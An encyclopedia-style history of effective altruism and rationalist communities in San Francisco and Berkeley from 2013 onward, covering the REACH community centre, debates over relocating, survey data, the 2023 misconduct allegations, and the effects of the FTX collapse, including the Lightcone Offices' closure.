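# Effective altruism groups in San Francisco and the Bay Area since 2014

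## How did the Bay Area groups begin, and why were they so close to the rationalists?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the ways of doing the most good. Its members give to charities they judge unusually effective and choose careers on the same basis. A growing number work to prevent disasters that could end human history. Much of the movement's activity takes place in local groups, which hold talks, dinners and discussion evenings. The San Francisco Bay Area has had such groups since the early 2010s, and for most of that time it has rivalled Oxford, in England, as the movement's main centre.

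San Francisco is on the west side of the bay. Berkeley, a university town next to Oakland, is across the water in the East Bay, about 45 minutes away. The South Bay, around San Jose and Palo Alto, is Silicon Valley. When effective altruists say "the Bay", they usually mean San Francisco or Berkeley.

The Bay Area had a rationalist community before it had an effective altruism one. Rationalists gather around the website LessWrong and related blogs, try to reason better, and often worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Anna Salamon advertised a local meetup for readers of LessWrong and its parent blog, Overcoming Bias, in March 2009. The name "effective altruism" dates only from 2011, when 17 people voted on a name for a new umbrella charity and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). So people in the Bay Area who took up the new name often already had friends from LessWrong and a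 habit of meeting them. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the two movements also share an interest in evidence and clear thinking and a concern about AI that pursues the wrong aims, and their memberships have always overlapped.

### Why the organisations came

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe, came to the Bay Area long before the others. LessWrong's user-maintained page *The SF Bay Area* dates the move to February 2005, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute. The institute told supporters at the time that the move would let it "stay in better contact with donors" and find staff and collaborators.

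GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few with the best evidence behind them, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the Oxford careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told supporters in May 2016 that its team would be fully in the Bay by October. The team spent that summer there, but Todd later reported that everyone had visas only by April 2017. The organisation moved back to the United Kingdom in 2019.

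Participants have disagreed about why so many organisations gathered in the Bay Area. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022), written for newcomers by two East Bay EA members signing as ES and Vaidehi, attributed the concentration to "founders' effects", meaning that important organisations had started in the region and others had collected around them. A commenter replied that, of the organisations ES and Vaidehi had in mind, only the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, had begun in the Bay. GiveWell had begun in New York, MIRI (the commenter thought) in Georgia, and LessWrong as a collaboration between people in different places. GiveWell and MIRI had moved to be closer to their funders, so the commenter suggested the term "funders' effects". The guide now includes both phrases.

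The commenter had the stronger argument. In 2005, MIRI gave donors as a reason for moving to the Bay Area. GiveWell moved there in 2013, two years after forming a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That timing is consistent with moving for donors, but does not prove it. Another commenter gave a reason unrelated to donors. With Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stanford and the University of California at Berkeley nearby, the region was probably the world's leading place for building AI, so anyone starting an AI safety organisation would have good reason to put it there. This can explain later arrivals better than MIRI's, since OpenAI did not exist until 2015.

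### Salons and summits

By mid-2013, a charity evaluator and an AI research institute were neighbours, and event organisers treated them as parts of one movement, though they worked on quite different subjects. On 27 June 2013, an Effective Altruism Salon held its first evening in San Francisco. The hosts listed it on the events site Meetup as *Effective Altruism on the Other Side of the Pond, with Holly Morgan*, and on LessWrong as *San Francisco* (2013). Morgan, then managing director of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the world's poorest people, was visiting briefly and had agreed to explain the English groups. Guests came at seven to a "work+life accelerator" called the Rise, heard a talk of about forty minutes, asked questions and stayed to talk.

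The hosts described a movement spread between "two very specific places", the Bay Area and Oxford. In the Bay Area they listed GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage Research, a research organisation. In Oxford they listed 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save and the Future of Humanity Institute, a university centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. CFAR, which ran workshops on reasoning, and MIRI, which worked on AI risk, were rationalist institutions. A newcomer who came that evening to hear about charity would have learned that both were part of the same cause.

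Leverage Research ran the first EA Summit that year, a seven-day event in the Bay Area. In *Effective Altruism Summit*, an account of the opening day for The Life You Can Save's blog, Morgan described living in a house with 75 other effective altruists and being grateful to have a second house down the road to sleep in. People from eight organisations introduced their work, including CFAR, MIRI, Leverage, Giving What We Can (whose members pledge part of their income to charity), 80,000 Hours and an animal charity. The philosopher Peter Singer spoke over Skype, and one lesson Morgan took from his talk was to avoid infighting. The EA Forum also lists keynotes by the investor Peter Thiel, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype.

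Leverage's event mattered for the local groups because representatives of poverty, animal and AI organisations spent a week eating and arguing together, and some of them lived nearby and could keep meeting afterwards. In 2014 the organisers split the gathering into a small residential retreat from 27 July to 1 August and a conference, open to more people, on the weekend of 2 and 3 August. They recruited for both on LessWrong, telling its readers that rationality and reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) were more than ever part of effective altruism.

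Ordinary meetups are less well documented. *Bay Area EA meetup* (2014), a notice on the EA Forum, gives little more than a date (30 September), a starting time (7:30) and an address on Oregon Street in Berkeley. GiveWell's invitation to an evening in early July 2015 gave more detail. The staff offered pizza at their San Francisco office and talks on their top charities and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making venture with Good Ventures that covered areas from American policy to global catastrophes. GiveWell had held research evenings before, but this one was for people with a strong interest in effective altruism, and the invitation expressly included "fans" of CFAR, MIRI and LessWrong. Later that summer, the movement's annual conference, by then called EA Global, took place on Google's campus in the South Bay.

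### Living on the same street

Many rationalists and effective altruists in Berkeley lived in group houses, so their contact with each other continued after events such as evenings at GiveWell. A group house is a shared house whose residents belong to the same community and often host its dinners and guests. High rents encouraged people to share, and the houses tended to be near each other.

Ward Street was the best-known cluster in 2017. That July the blogger Scott Alexander, who was about to move to California, told readers that the street was "quickly becoming the center of the rationalist scene in Berkeley" and that residents were encouraging this so that as many people as possible could live near each other. He said a house there with three bedrooms and one bathroom was becoming vacant, at $4,100 a month. Readers could rent all of it, or ask for one room and hope that two others would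 take the rest. The notice, which is preserved on LessWrong, shows how a neighbourhood could grow out of a blog's readership without any organisation planning it.

In *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon*, Raymond Arnold (2018) compared Berkeley with New York, where Arnold had helped to run the LessWrong group before moving. New York had around 30 members. Berkeley had a few hundred, perhaps a hundred of them within walking distance of each other, and Arnold called it a village, where a trip to the deli meant running into a rationalist. But Berkeley had almost no public meetups, while New York held one every week, with a talk or an exercise that gave shy visitors something to do. Berkeley's talks and workshops happened in private houses, and a person without friends there had the "weird sense that something is happening but you can't tell where".

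Arnold's explanation was that people in Berkeley had more attractive things to do than run meetups. In New York, the meetup was the one obvious place for an energetic member to contribute. In Berkeley, the same person could volunteer for an AI institute or a start-up, and people who did try running meetups soon made friends through them and left for other projects. Welcoming strangers also brought little prestige among people who admired whoever could tell an exciting story about saving the world. Group houses could not replace meetups for long, because residents sometimes wanted an evening to themselves.

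### REACH

Sarah Spikes, a software engineer who also goes by Stardust, had lived in Berkeley group houses since 2015. Spikes was the contact person for newcomers to the area and often had to tell those who asked how to get involved that the interesting conversations took place at other people's private events. When Spikes offered to meet and get acquainted first, they rarely replied. In 2018 Spikes wrote that many members of the Berkeley community, Spikes included, were lonely, depressed or anxious, though outsiders spoke of it as a magical hub. At that time LessWrong readers met in Berkeley and San Francisco, but the regular EA meetups were in the South Bay, an hour or more away.

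In February 2018 Spikes started a weekly EA meetup at CFAR's office, where guests had to get through a sometimes-locked gate, a locked door and a locked lift. The next month Spikes rented the floor below Event Horizon, a rationalist group house, for $4,500 out of personal savings, and spent about $1,000 more fitting it out. CFAR and MIRI had once had their office there, followed by a café that hosted regular rationalist meetups until it closed. Spikes opened the space as the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH), a drop-in centre with desks by day, events in the evening and cheap beds for visitors.

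Ben Hoffman (2018) argued for a shared place in *Humans need places*, writing that if effective altruism or rationality were a religion, it would have a church or temple where people could be together. People could share a building without sharing every belief. Spikes, who had studied computer science at Stanford, wrote on the EA Forum that people at MIRI and CFAR had been unconvincing about the dangers of AI, which seemed to Spikes like a problem of reckless or malicious humans.

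Money was short from the start. CEA, where Spikes had worked until February, turned down a grant application in April because the group had no track record and no clear measure of success. Small donors on the crowdfunding site Patreon pledged $2,500 a month within about two weeks. In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000. In *Last Chance to Fund the Berkeley REACH*, Cody Wild, Tessa Alexanian and Ray Arnold (2018) told readers of LessWrong that the centre would lose its rooms unless they pledged another $2,260 a month, or about $27,000 at once, within two days. They wrote that they "won't argue that this is effective altruism". Their argument was that people spend money on things that make them happier, and that a community was a good thing to buy.

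A commenter from the Prague community, whom others addressed as Jan, was not persuaded. Jan argued that Berkeley already had plenty of spaces, including CFAR's office, where a visitor waited perhaps a minute for someone to open the door. Jan suspected that a little difficulty might even help, since newcomers who settled for the easy place might never get to the harder places where they would gain more. If a community of hundreds could not raise the rent, Jan thought, perhaps only a small part of it wanted the centre, and it was unclear why grant-makers should step in. Jan also feared that visitors would judge the whole movement by a visibly poor centre with an exchange of donated clothes, and that this would put serious visitors off.

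Arnold and others answered that a minute at the door mattered more than it seemed, because guests who have to ring feel like a nuisance and stop dropping in. CFAR did not seem to want to be a community centre. Paying someone $10 an hour to keep its door open twelve hours a day would cost around $40,000 a year, the same order of magnitude as running REACH. One regular host admitted that the meetup would survive in a library or university room, but less comfortably. Jan was right that other rooms existed, but the supporters wanted a place that strangers could enter without an introduction, and none of the alternatives offered that. After a later visit, Jan wrote that REACH was "moving in good direction".

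Donors answered the appeal with about $18,000 in one-off gifts, and REACH took a lease from 1 August 2018 to 31 August 2019. In the September *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update* (2018), Spikes counted 909 signed-in visits by about 300 people between late April and the end of August, roughly seven a day, and guessed that at least a fifth of visits had gone unrecorded. The centre held three to six events a week. Pledges of $4,478 a month and about $1,500 from letting rooms together almost exactly covered the rent. Institutions also gave money later that year. Spikes reported that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on existential risk, granted $24,000 in October. The EA Meta Fund, which pays for work that strengthens the movement itself, gave $5,000 in November for a panel to settle disputes, and CEA reversed its spring decision and gave $14,000 towards rent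 in December.

When a donor asked what results would show within a year that REACH was valuable by EA standards, Spikes declined to make predictions but suggested possible measures: jobs found, projects started and careers changed. At least one person had found a short contract through the centre. Most EA meetups there drew between 8 and 25 people, with about four regulars. Spikes also wrote that Berkeley had had no EA meetups before REACH. That can't be literally true, given the 2014 gathering on Oregon Street, but Berkeley may well have had no regular ones.

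REACH has since closed, but when and why remain to be established. The problem it addressed persisted. *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) described an "entry problem" in the local community, with many listed groups inactive and conversation having moved to private chat servers.

### Berkeley in the summer of 2022

Four years after REACH opened, ES and Vaidehi wrote for people who, like those who had once written to Spikes, already planned to come. They tried to be frank about the drawbacks. They wrote that Berkeley's EA community overlapped with the rationalists more than any other EA community did. MIRI, CFAR and Redwood Research, a newer AI safety organisation, all worked there. Most of the senior or heavily involved people were longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, and worked on AI safety. The community had also picked up the rationalists'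 directness, which could strike a stranger as rude. A newcomer with other interests might feel alienated, and the mood could be "doom-y" even at parties.

San Francisco's community was milder than the one across the bay, with more professionals and fewer rationalists. GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and a start-up making alternatives to meat had offices in the city. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable AI models, were also there. People moved freely between the two sides of the bay.

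*An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* recommended that people who knew nobody in Berkeley go to the monthly dinners at two EA group houses, the Lodge and the Burrow, and to the picnics and hikes held every couple of months. A room within fifteen minutes' walk of the centre cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month. Young people often shared, each paying $900 to $1,200. Summer programmes had filled the town with visitors, and the Lodge had no space for guests for several weeks. According to the guide, it was unclear how many of the events would continue after August.

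During the day, much of the community worked in two downtown offices, whose addresses ES and Vaidehi would not print. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran the Lightcone Offices for AI alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), longtermist organisers and some rationalists. About 140 people had access, and about 40 worked there in a given week. Redwood Research ran Constellation, which hosted whole organisations more than individuals. Staff from Open Philanthropy, CEA, MIRI and the FTX Future Fund (the grant-making fund of a cryptocurrency exchange) had desks there. In July, Constellation had no application form. Both offices provided meals and nap rooms. ES and Vaidehi warned applicants that they would probably not get into either office and might never learn why, but a member could bring them in as a guest for lunch.

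## Should effective altruists move to Berkeley?

From about 2016, well before ES and Vaidehi wrote their guide, people were arguing over whether others should move to Berkeley. The debate took place mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, among people who had moved to Berkeley, decided not to, or moved away.

One LessWrong contributor called moving to the Bay Area one of the best things a person could do to reduce existential risk, because the region had jobs at sympathetic organisations and hundreds of like-minded people with whom to start new ones. Funders and AI labs were also close by. People left behind in other cities were more doubtful. One wrote of enthusiastic friends who made the "pilgrimage to Berkeley", went quiet online, and six months later no longer seemed like themselves. Another reported that a winter solstice gathering in the Bay Area had turned out to be about the loneliness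 of newcomers, who arrived expecting a community and found a few well-connected people whose time everyone wanted.

### CFAR's figures

Supporters of moving could point to CFAR's (2017) surveys of its workshop alumni, conducted in May 2016 and again, with a revised form, in June 2017. Staff read each reply and judged whether the person was on a high-impact path, whether that path was much better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. (For donors, the threshold was $5,000 to effective charities, or a plan to give 5% of income.) Of 894 alumni, 159 met all three criteria, which CFAR called an "increase in expected impact". Among those 159, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other respondents.

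CFAR itself warned that this did not prove causation. People who are especially excited about rationality and effective altruism may be more likely both to move and to do important work, whether or not moving helps.

CFAR's definitions add to the difficulty, because it counted people as gainers only if it had changed their path and as movers only if it had prompted their move. Anyone strongly influenced by the workshops was therefore likely to be in both groups. Some of the jobs were also in Berkeley. CFAR listed 15 of the gainers under work with MIRI and another 13 under work with CFAR or two related programmes, and some of them must have moved for the job. About half the alumni never answered, and CFAR classed roughly a quarter of those who did as non-gainers only because their answers gave too little detail to judge. The survey had no comparison group of equally keen people who stayed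 at home, so it could not show that moving caused the gain.

Even at face value, the figures leave 71% of the gainers who had not moved on CFAR's account.

### The case for the East Coast

A 2022 post on the EA Forum proposed that the American movement should centre itself on the corridor from Boston to Washington. The advice was for people starting new programmes, organisations and events, and AI safety organisations already in the Bay could stay. The author thought people were choosing the Bay out of habit, since nobody had ever deliberately picked it as a hub. The post gave five reasons, starting with the one the author thought strongest.

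One argument for the East Coast was that organisers recruit mainly among students, and it has many more of the highest-ranked universities. A critic who had lived in Boston, New York and Washington agreed with the conclusion but thought this was a poor argument for it, because people who recruit students can live near them, and graduates go elsewhere once they have careers. The director of the New York EA group answered that students need mentors and possible employers nearby. That is a good reason for some professionals to live in Boston, but it doesn't give any particular person a reason to leave Berkeley.

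The author accepted that AI work belonged in the Bay, but thought biosecurity fit better in Boston or Baltimore and policy in Washington, and noted that animal welfare already had a base in New York. The critic replied that counting causes means little without knowing how many people work on each. Another commenter, who was about to leave California because of the cost, still called the case for keeping the main hub there "totally ironclad" for anyone who thought AI the greatest danger, because the leading labs and the researchers worth recruiting were there. An Israeli commenter objected that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was mostly in London and that Google and Meta spread their researchers widely. With OpenAI and Anthropic both in San Francisco, the case for AI safety people to move to the Bay holds up well, but it doesn't extend to people who work on pandemics.

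The author's third reason was travel. A direct flight to London takes about eight hours from New York and eleven from San Francisco, though Sydney and Singapore are closer to San Francisco. Boston and Washington are each under two hours from New York by air. Public transport within the eastern cities is also better, and the author guessed that a typical member would save more than $400 a month by leaving the Bay. One New Yorker agreed, citing a subway commute of under thirty minutes. Working at the same employer's Californian office would have meant driving at least an hour from Berkeley or San Francisco to San Jose.

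But the comparison was between one metropolitan area and three. A commenter from Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggested that a place is a hub only if any two people in it could easily meet every week. Oxford and London come much closer to meeting this standard than Boston, New York and Washington do. Effective altruists in the Bay Area had also clustered in Berkeley, which suggests that short distances matter a great deal to them.

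The author's own cost figures were mixed. Boston and Washington were cheaper than the Bay Area, but New York was more expensive and had higher taxes. The critic added that if rent were decisive, the post should have recommended moving to the countryside. The cost argument was stronger for remote workers, who paid Bay Area rents for jobs they could do anywhere.

The last reason was reputation. Critics often described effective altruism as the pet project of Silicon Valley billionaires, and the author hoped that spreading across more cities would weaken the charge. Commenters doubted it would, because the money would still come from Silicon Valley and because Oxford, which the author offered as a respectable association, suggests elitism to many people.

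The commenter from Cambridge also raised a problem that none of the five reasons addressed. People go to Berkeley because other people go there, so the advantage belongs to whichever place people expect others to choose. To change that expectation, large organisations would have to move together, which would take weeks or months of their whole staff's time. A founder who went east alone would give up the funders and collaborators without creating a new hub. Another commenter said that MIRI had recently considered moving to Bellingham, a cheaper city in Washington State, but had quietly dropped the plan because the established community was too important.

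The post showed that "the Bay" was a poor default for people outside AI safety, but not that the hub should move. Several commenters who disliked its arguments made much the same point about the Bay. One, who was working on a group in Austin, Texas, thought the movement was now large enough for people to build groups wherever they wanted to live.

### How many lived there

The 2022 post relied on the 2020 EA Survey, an online questionnaire for people in the movement. The post counted 100 of 1,163 respondents (8.6%) in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and 50 in Oxford. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey, put the Bay Area's share that year at 6.3%, down from 9% a year earlier. The post probably used a different total, since its London figure is also higher than the official one. In the newest geographic figures, from Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024*,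 London had overtaken the Bay Area.

| Survey year | Bay Area | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 2020 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Washington, at 3.8%, had also passed New York by 2024. Elsey and Moss cautioned against reading such changes as growth or decline, because a keen local organiser can persuade many more members to fill in the survey. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. An unusually small share of Bay Area respondents belonged to a local EA group. In an old community, people may stay involved through jobs and friends instead, but newcomers don't have these yet.

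### "Come to the Bay over the summer"

In the early 2020s, effective altruists in the Bay often told promising students to come for the summer and "skill up", without saying what the students would do there. Luise, a new community organiser who had accepted such an invitation, tried to explain the advice in *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022).

Luise wrote that Berkeley was like a year-round effective altruism conference. Well-known researchers had time to talk, and they more readily trusted strangers who had already been admitted to the office where they met. Luise also learned things in conversation that were hard to learn elsewhere, such as which research programmes rested on incompatible assumptions. Luise had planned to become an alignment researcher without knowing about those disagreements, and could have spent a long time on an approach before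 judging it hopeless. Being around people who acted on their beliefs made it easier to do the same, and Luise had never worked so hard. Luise thought that talking to people whom the Bay had influenced would give someone less than half of the benefit of being there.

Jan Kulveit answered that much of this would read as a generic guide to social climbing if "EA" were replaced by any other prestigious scene. Kulveit allowed that climbing could be useful, but said it took time away from learning mathematics or building things. Luise replied that the two were hard to separate for an organiser, and that without the networking, Luise would probably still have been running a reading group for about six people. Another commenter had mapped the main schools of alignment research from online discussions, and thought that skill came from textbooks and hard projects.

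Chana, who worked on CEA's community health team but wrote in a personal capacity, pointed out that desks in good offices and time with senior people were limited, so each visitor who followed the advice left less for the next. Visitors could not count on finding a mentor, a desk or a ready-made circle of friends. Someone who had lived in the Bay for two and a half years reported trouble getting into its social scenes. Others asked who could afford an unpaid summer there. One person replied that funders had money for promising AI safety people in that position, but this did little to help people the funders had not yet noticed.

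In June 2023, as new visitors were reading the post, Luise added a correction that conceded most of what the critics had said about who would benefit. Luise still thought the Bay was great, but admitted to having been overconfident and not having seen how much the benefit depended on an outgoing personality and access to a good office. Many visitors disliked the place, maybe as many as liked it. They complained that everyone was the same kind of alignment enthusiast, that men far outnumbered women, and that the community was an echo chamber. Luise considered Oxford, London and Cambridge in England good alternatives.

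In February 2023, a visitor came to Berkeley after a friend had spoken of "corrupting forces" in the Bay, and collected more detailed accounts. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with about thirty, and turned the experiences of around ten into short anonymous stories with mostly Shakespearean names. Most of the people worked on AI alignment. The visitor met them during the stay rather than sampling the community, and chose some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising. The visitor also invited complaints by asking what made people feel alienated and when they had found it hard to speak up. But the subjects checked the drafts and said months later whether they still agreed.

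"Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoided asking stupid questions because he thought an elitist community would dismiss him, though he held this view less strongly by publication. "Valentine" met an established professional by chance, received an invitation to an office party he would otherwise never have heard of, and had useful conversations there with prominent researchers. He compared this to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next level. "Brutus" was competing with his friends for jobs and grants, and worried when they didn't invite him to parties. In his first week, "Romeo" felt he had come home, among people who took the possible end of the world seriously. A reader who had stayed in Berkeley for up to six weeks at a time added that more than a quarter of the guests at nearly every social event worked in the same office as the reader.

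### Work, housing and dating

When colleagues are also housemates, friends and partners, a person who complains about one of them can lose several of these relationships at once. In February 2023, TIME reported allegations by seven women connected with effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Its reporter spoke to more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents from the time. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area.

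Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who moved to San Francisco and joined EA meetups there, told TIME that men at informal gatherings pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous groups, and shamed or pressured her when she refused. Several women said men who controlled careers used the popularity of polyamory to draw younger women into relationships. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people controlled the jobs.

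TIME's most detailed case was about a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. The house often held EA events but had no formal tie to the movement. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, one of the house's two leaders, of sexual misconduct. The other leader, a woman, said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. Both women said that the residents then turned on the female leader, and that a mediator brought in by a resident seemed most concerned about the man's career. The mediator said that TIME's sources had misrepresented her words and that she believed the women.

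The man denied both women's allegations. He said his former girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup, and that the female leader was using the allegations to keep control of the house. Police confirmed the women had filed two reports, and he resigned as leader of the house. The reports and his resignation don't establish what he did, and TIME reported no charge or court finding.

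Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious matters. She asked how anyone could tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". On the EA Forum, she replied that the article misrepresented her team's response. She said the team had acted on some of the incidents years before, for instance by banning the accused from its events. In other cases it had offered help and heard nothing back, and some incidents were new to it. Nobody had a reliable count of the movement's members, so neither the complaints nor TIME's interviews could establish whether women were at greater risk there than elsewhere.

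Some commenters on the Forum saw no reason to think effective altruism was worse than other movements. Others said it might be because its members were mostly young and male, shared houses, and often gave each other grants directly rather than through an employer. One woman with seven years in the movement described her experience of this, though she did not accuse anyone of assault. She had moved to the Bay for a doctorate and needed workspace, contacts and extra funding, all of which a couple of people controlled. As far as she knew, they were men, and at least one had asked her out, respectfully. She never reported anything because no single act seemed serious enough, and because so few women worked in her field that she could not have stayed anonymous.

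In March, Bloomberg published further allegations, which were quoted in the EA Forum post *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*. One woman said that an AI researcher she had dated had committed sexual misconduct against her, and that she had gone to the San Francisco police. *I'm a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism* gives a secondhand account, from a friend of the writer, that several men in the Bay had ranked the local EA women they wanted to sleep with. In *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*, one of TIME's sources blamed the wider AI and start-up scene, with its investor money, parties in shared houses and large gaps in power between rich researchers and young women.

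One incident in TIME's article did lead to action against a named person. Wise told the board of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity, that the incident involved Owen Cotton-Barratt, had happened more than five years earlier, and had been known to her since 2021. Catherine Low, of the same CEA team, later wrote that the charity had kept him out of its events and offices for nine months and was still deciding how to deal with him. Her colleagues studied the experiences of women and non-binary people in the movement and sent recommendations to EA organisations and groups, but have not published the study.

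### Berkeley or San Francisco?

People who decided on the Bay Area still had to choose a side of the bay. In 2023 a former San Francisco resident posted *PSA* on LessWrong to say that the rationalist community was in Berkeley and Oakland. San Francisco lost people to the East Bay, as other cities did, but faster because the move was so easy. Outsiders thought of the region as one place and discovered only after moving how much the train ride across the bay affected their social lives. Some people who worked in San Francisco or the South Bay put up with awful commutes to live near their friends.

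A commenter who had lived in all three cities broadly agreed. The commenter said that most group houses were in Berkeley or north Oakland, and that even downtown Oakland had been too far away to walk to friends' homes. The commenter had met few of the newer arrivals since moving to San Francisco.

Another commenter, who had moved from the East Bay to San Francisco, thought the notice understated the city's appeal. Berkeley had more "deep rationalists", but the commenter said San Francisco had enough to form a community, as well as the big AI companies, whose staff knew LessWrong well. The commenter also found people outside the movement more ambitious there, and recommended the Hayes Valley neighbourhood. Neither commenter praised the South Bay, which the second thought almost everyone interesting had left. A reader in Portland, Oregon, questioned whether size mattered so much, saying that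 about 20 regulars provided enough friends and variety, and that 200 would add little except for people looking for partners or professional contacts. A Berkeley resident replied that a larger community also made a rationalist choir possible.

By late 2025, many people's first experience of Berkeley was a weekend at Lighthaven, a former hotel that Lightcone Infrastructure runs as an event venue. In December, a member of its events staff published a LessWrong post titled *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* The post describes a man, a composite of several real people, who went to a rationalist festival there, talked late into the night with strangers who already felt like friends, and moved to Berkeley. He then found that half of those friends lived in Austin, Seattle, New York or abroad, that the rest had jobs, and that he no longer had catered dinners.

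The author had loved a similar gathering in New York, noticed that the people there who mattered most lived in Boston, and moved to Boston in 2019. The author advised readers to find out where the people they talked to lived and to consider moving there. The author ran the New York gathering and was selling tickets to it in the same post, but acknowledged that Berkeley had more rationalists than anywhere else.

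A Berkeley resident agreed with the warning but chose to stay, and called the town "uniquely weird" because so much of its social life was tied to work. Another commenter, who had been heavily involved in the New York community before moving to Berkeley, called the move "an incredibly good decision for my social life". They wanted to spend nearly all their free time with rationalist and EA friends, and could do so in Berkeley. They had found it easy to get to know people but attributed this to luck, having heard of others who arrived without a job in the field and took years to find a good circle of friends.

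## What did the FTX collapse change?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019 by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, unable to repay customers whose deposits had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda, a hedge fund, a few years before FTX, according to the Delaware Bankruptcy Court's summary of one of the lawsuits that followed. Alameda started in Berkeley in 2017 and drew many of its first staff from effective altruism. By 2022, FTX's tie to the Bay Area was mostly financial. Future Fund staff worked from Constellation, and Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants that year. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, later wrote on the EA Forum that the money had mostly paid for the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and a sister site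 for alignment research. Lightcone had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed.

### A conference three weeks later

Three organisers ran the EAGxBerkeley conference, with CEA's support, at a convention centre in Oakland from 2 to 4 December 2022. About 900 people applied, and between 550 and 600 attended. It had around 50 speakers and 110 sessions, and 31 organisations had stalls at a careers fair. Only 34% of attendees answered the survey. They rated their likelihood of recommending the conference to a friend at 8.5 out of 10 and said they had made about eight new contacts each.

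People complained most about the food. Some also found the event too focused on AI safety, which the organisers had emphasised because so many applicants and nearby speakers worked on it. A few complaints were more serious. One person had met attendees who thought AI was coming too soon to bother with the health of the community. Another almost gave up on the movement after hearing people say that effective altruists' well-being should come before other people's.

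The turnout is weak evidence that the scandal didn't trouble people much, because the organisers had opened applications by mid-October and many attendees had probably applied before FTX failed. But they still came, and none of the remarks the organisers published on the conference's culture was about FTX.

### What the Lightcone Offices cost

The Lightcone Offices, by contrast, closed within five months of the bankruptcy. Lightcone had opened them in August 2021 to find out whether anyone would use such a place. It rented the rooms from WeWork, which leases furnished offices on short terms, and had the offices running in three weeks.

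*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, 2023) includes a chart of how many people used a keycard each week in 2022. Habryka thought guests would add 30 to 50% to those numbers. He estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices in all, including guests and people who came only for parties.

Lightcone paid $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors, or $1.32 million a year. Staff time added roughly $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $1.4 million. ES and Vaidehi counted about 40 people a week, which works out to around $2,750 per person per month before staff time. Habryka admitted that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be because Lightcone had put off signing a long lease.

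A commenter totaled these costs over eighteen months and got $2.1 million. Habryka replied that the true total was closer to $3 million, because Lightcone had rented a second floor for five or six months and spent more on food during that time. His figures account for most of the gap. Six months of a second floor adds $420,000, and doubling the food bill for that time would add another $210,000. He put the furniture at about $136,000, which brings the total to just under $2.9 million. The $3 million therefore covers the whole life of the offices, not one year.

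### Why Lightcone closed them

In late January 2023 Pace told members that the offices would close on 24 March. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI and AI Impacts, which research AI and its risks, and Encultured, a start-up. The team had planned to move everyone to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel it had just bought, but now wanted a "clean break".

Habryka said he had built the offices on the assumption that effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so that helping them do more of what they were already doing was valuable. He no longer trusted them enough to believe this, and thought there was a real chance that helping the community grow was bad for the world. He saw FTX as an extreme case of the movement's common tendency to be loose about honesty and to justify aggressive plans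 by the good they were supposed to do.

Much of Habryka's criticism was about the AI labs. He thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world where none of them existed. He also criticized research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training an AI model on people's ratings of its answers. Some safety researchers had worked on it to control how models behave. Habryka guessed that it had mainly made models easier to sell, and so drew investment into a race between Microsoft and Google.

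Habryka summed up Anthropic's plan as "we are the good guys." The company would build powerful AI, gain a say in decisions when it became dangerous, and then be more careful than the others. He did not think this was bound to fail, but he thought it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as just one more competitor. He offered these views as guesses and said he was quite uncertain how much the community had sped up AI.

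Pace complained that many new effective altruists wanted an interesting, well-paid job among "nice nerds" more than they wanted to do what was right. One member told him it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or was working out how to get rewarded, since both asked the same questions. Another had come to the offices on a project to find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky", the founder of LessWrong. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, this person admitted to not knowing much about him.

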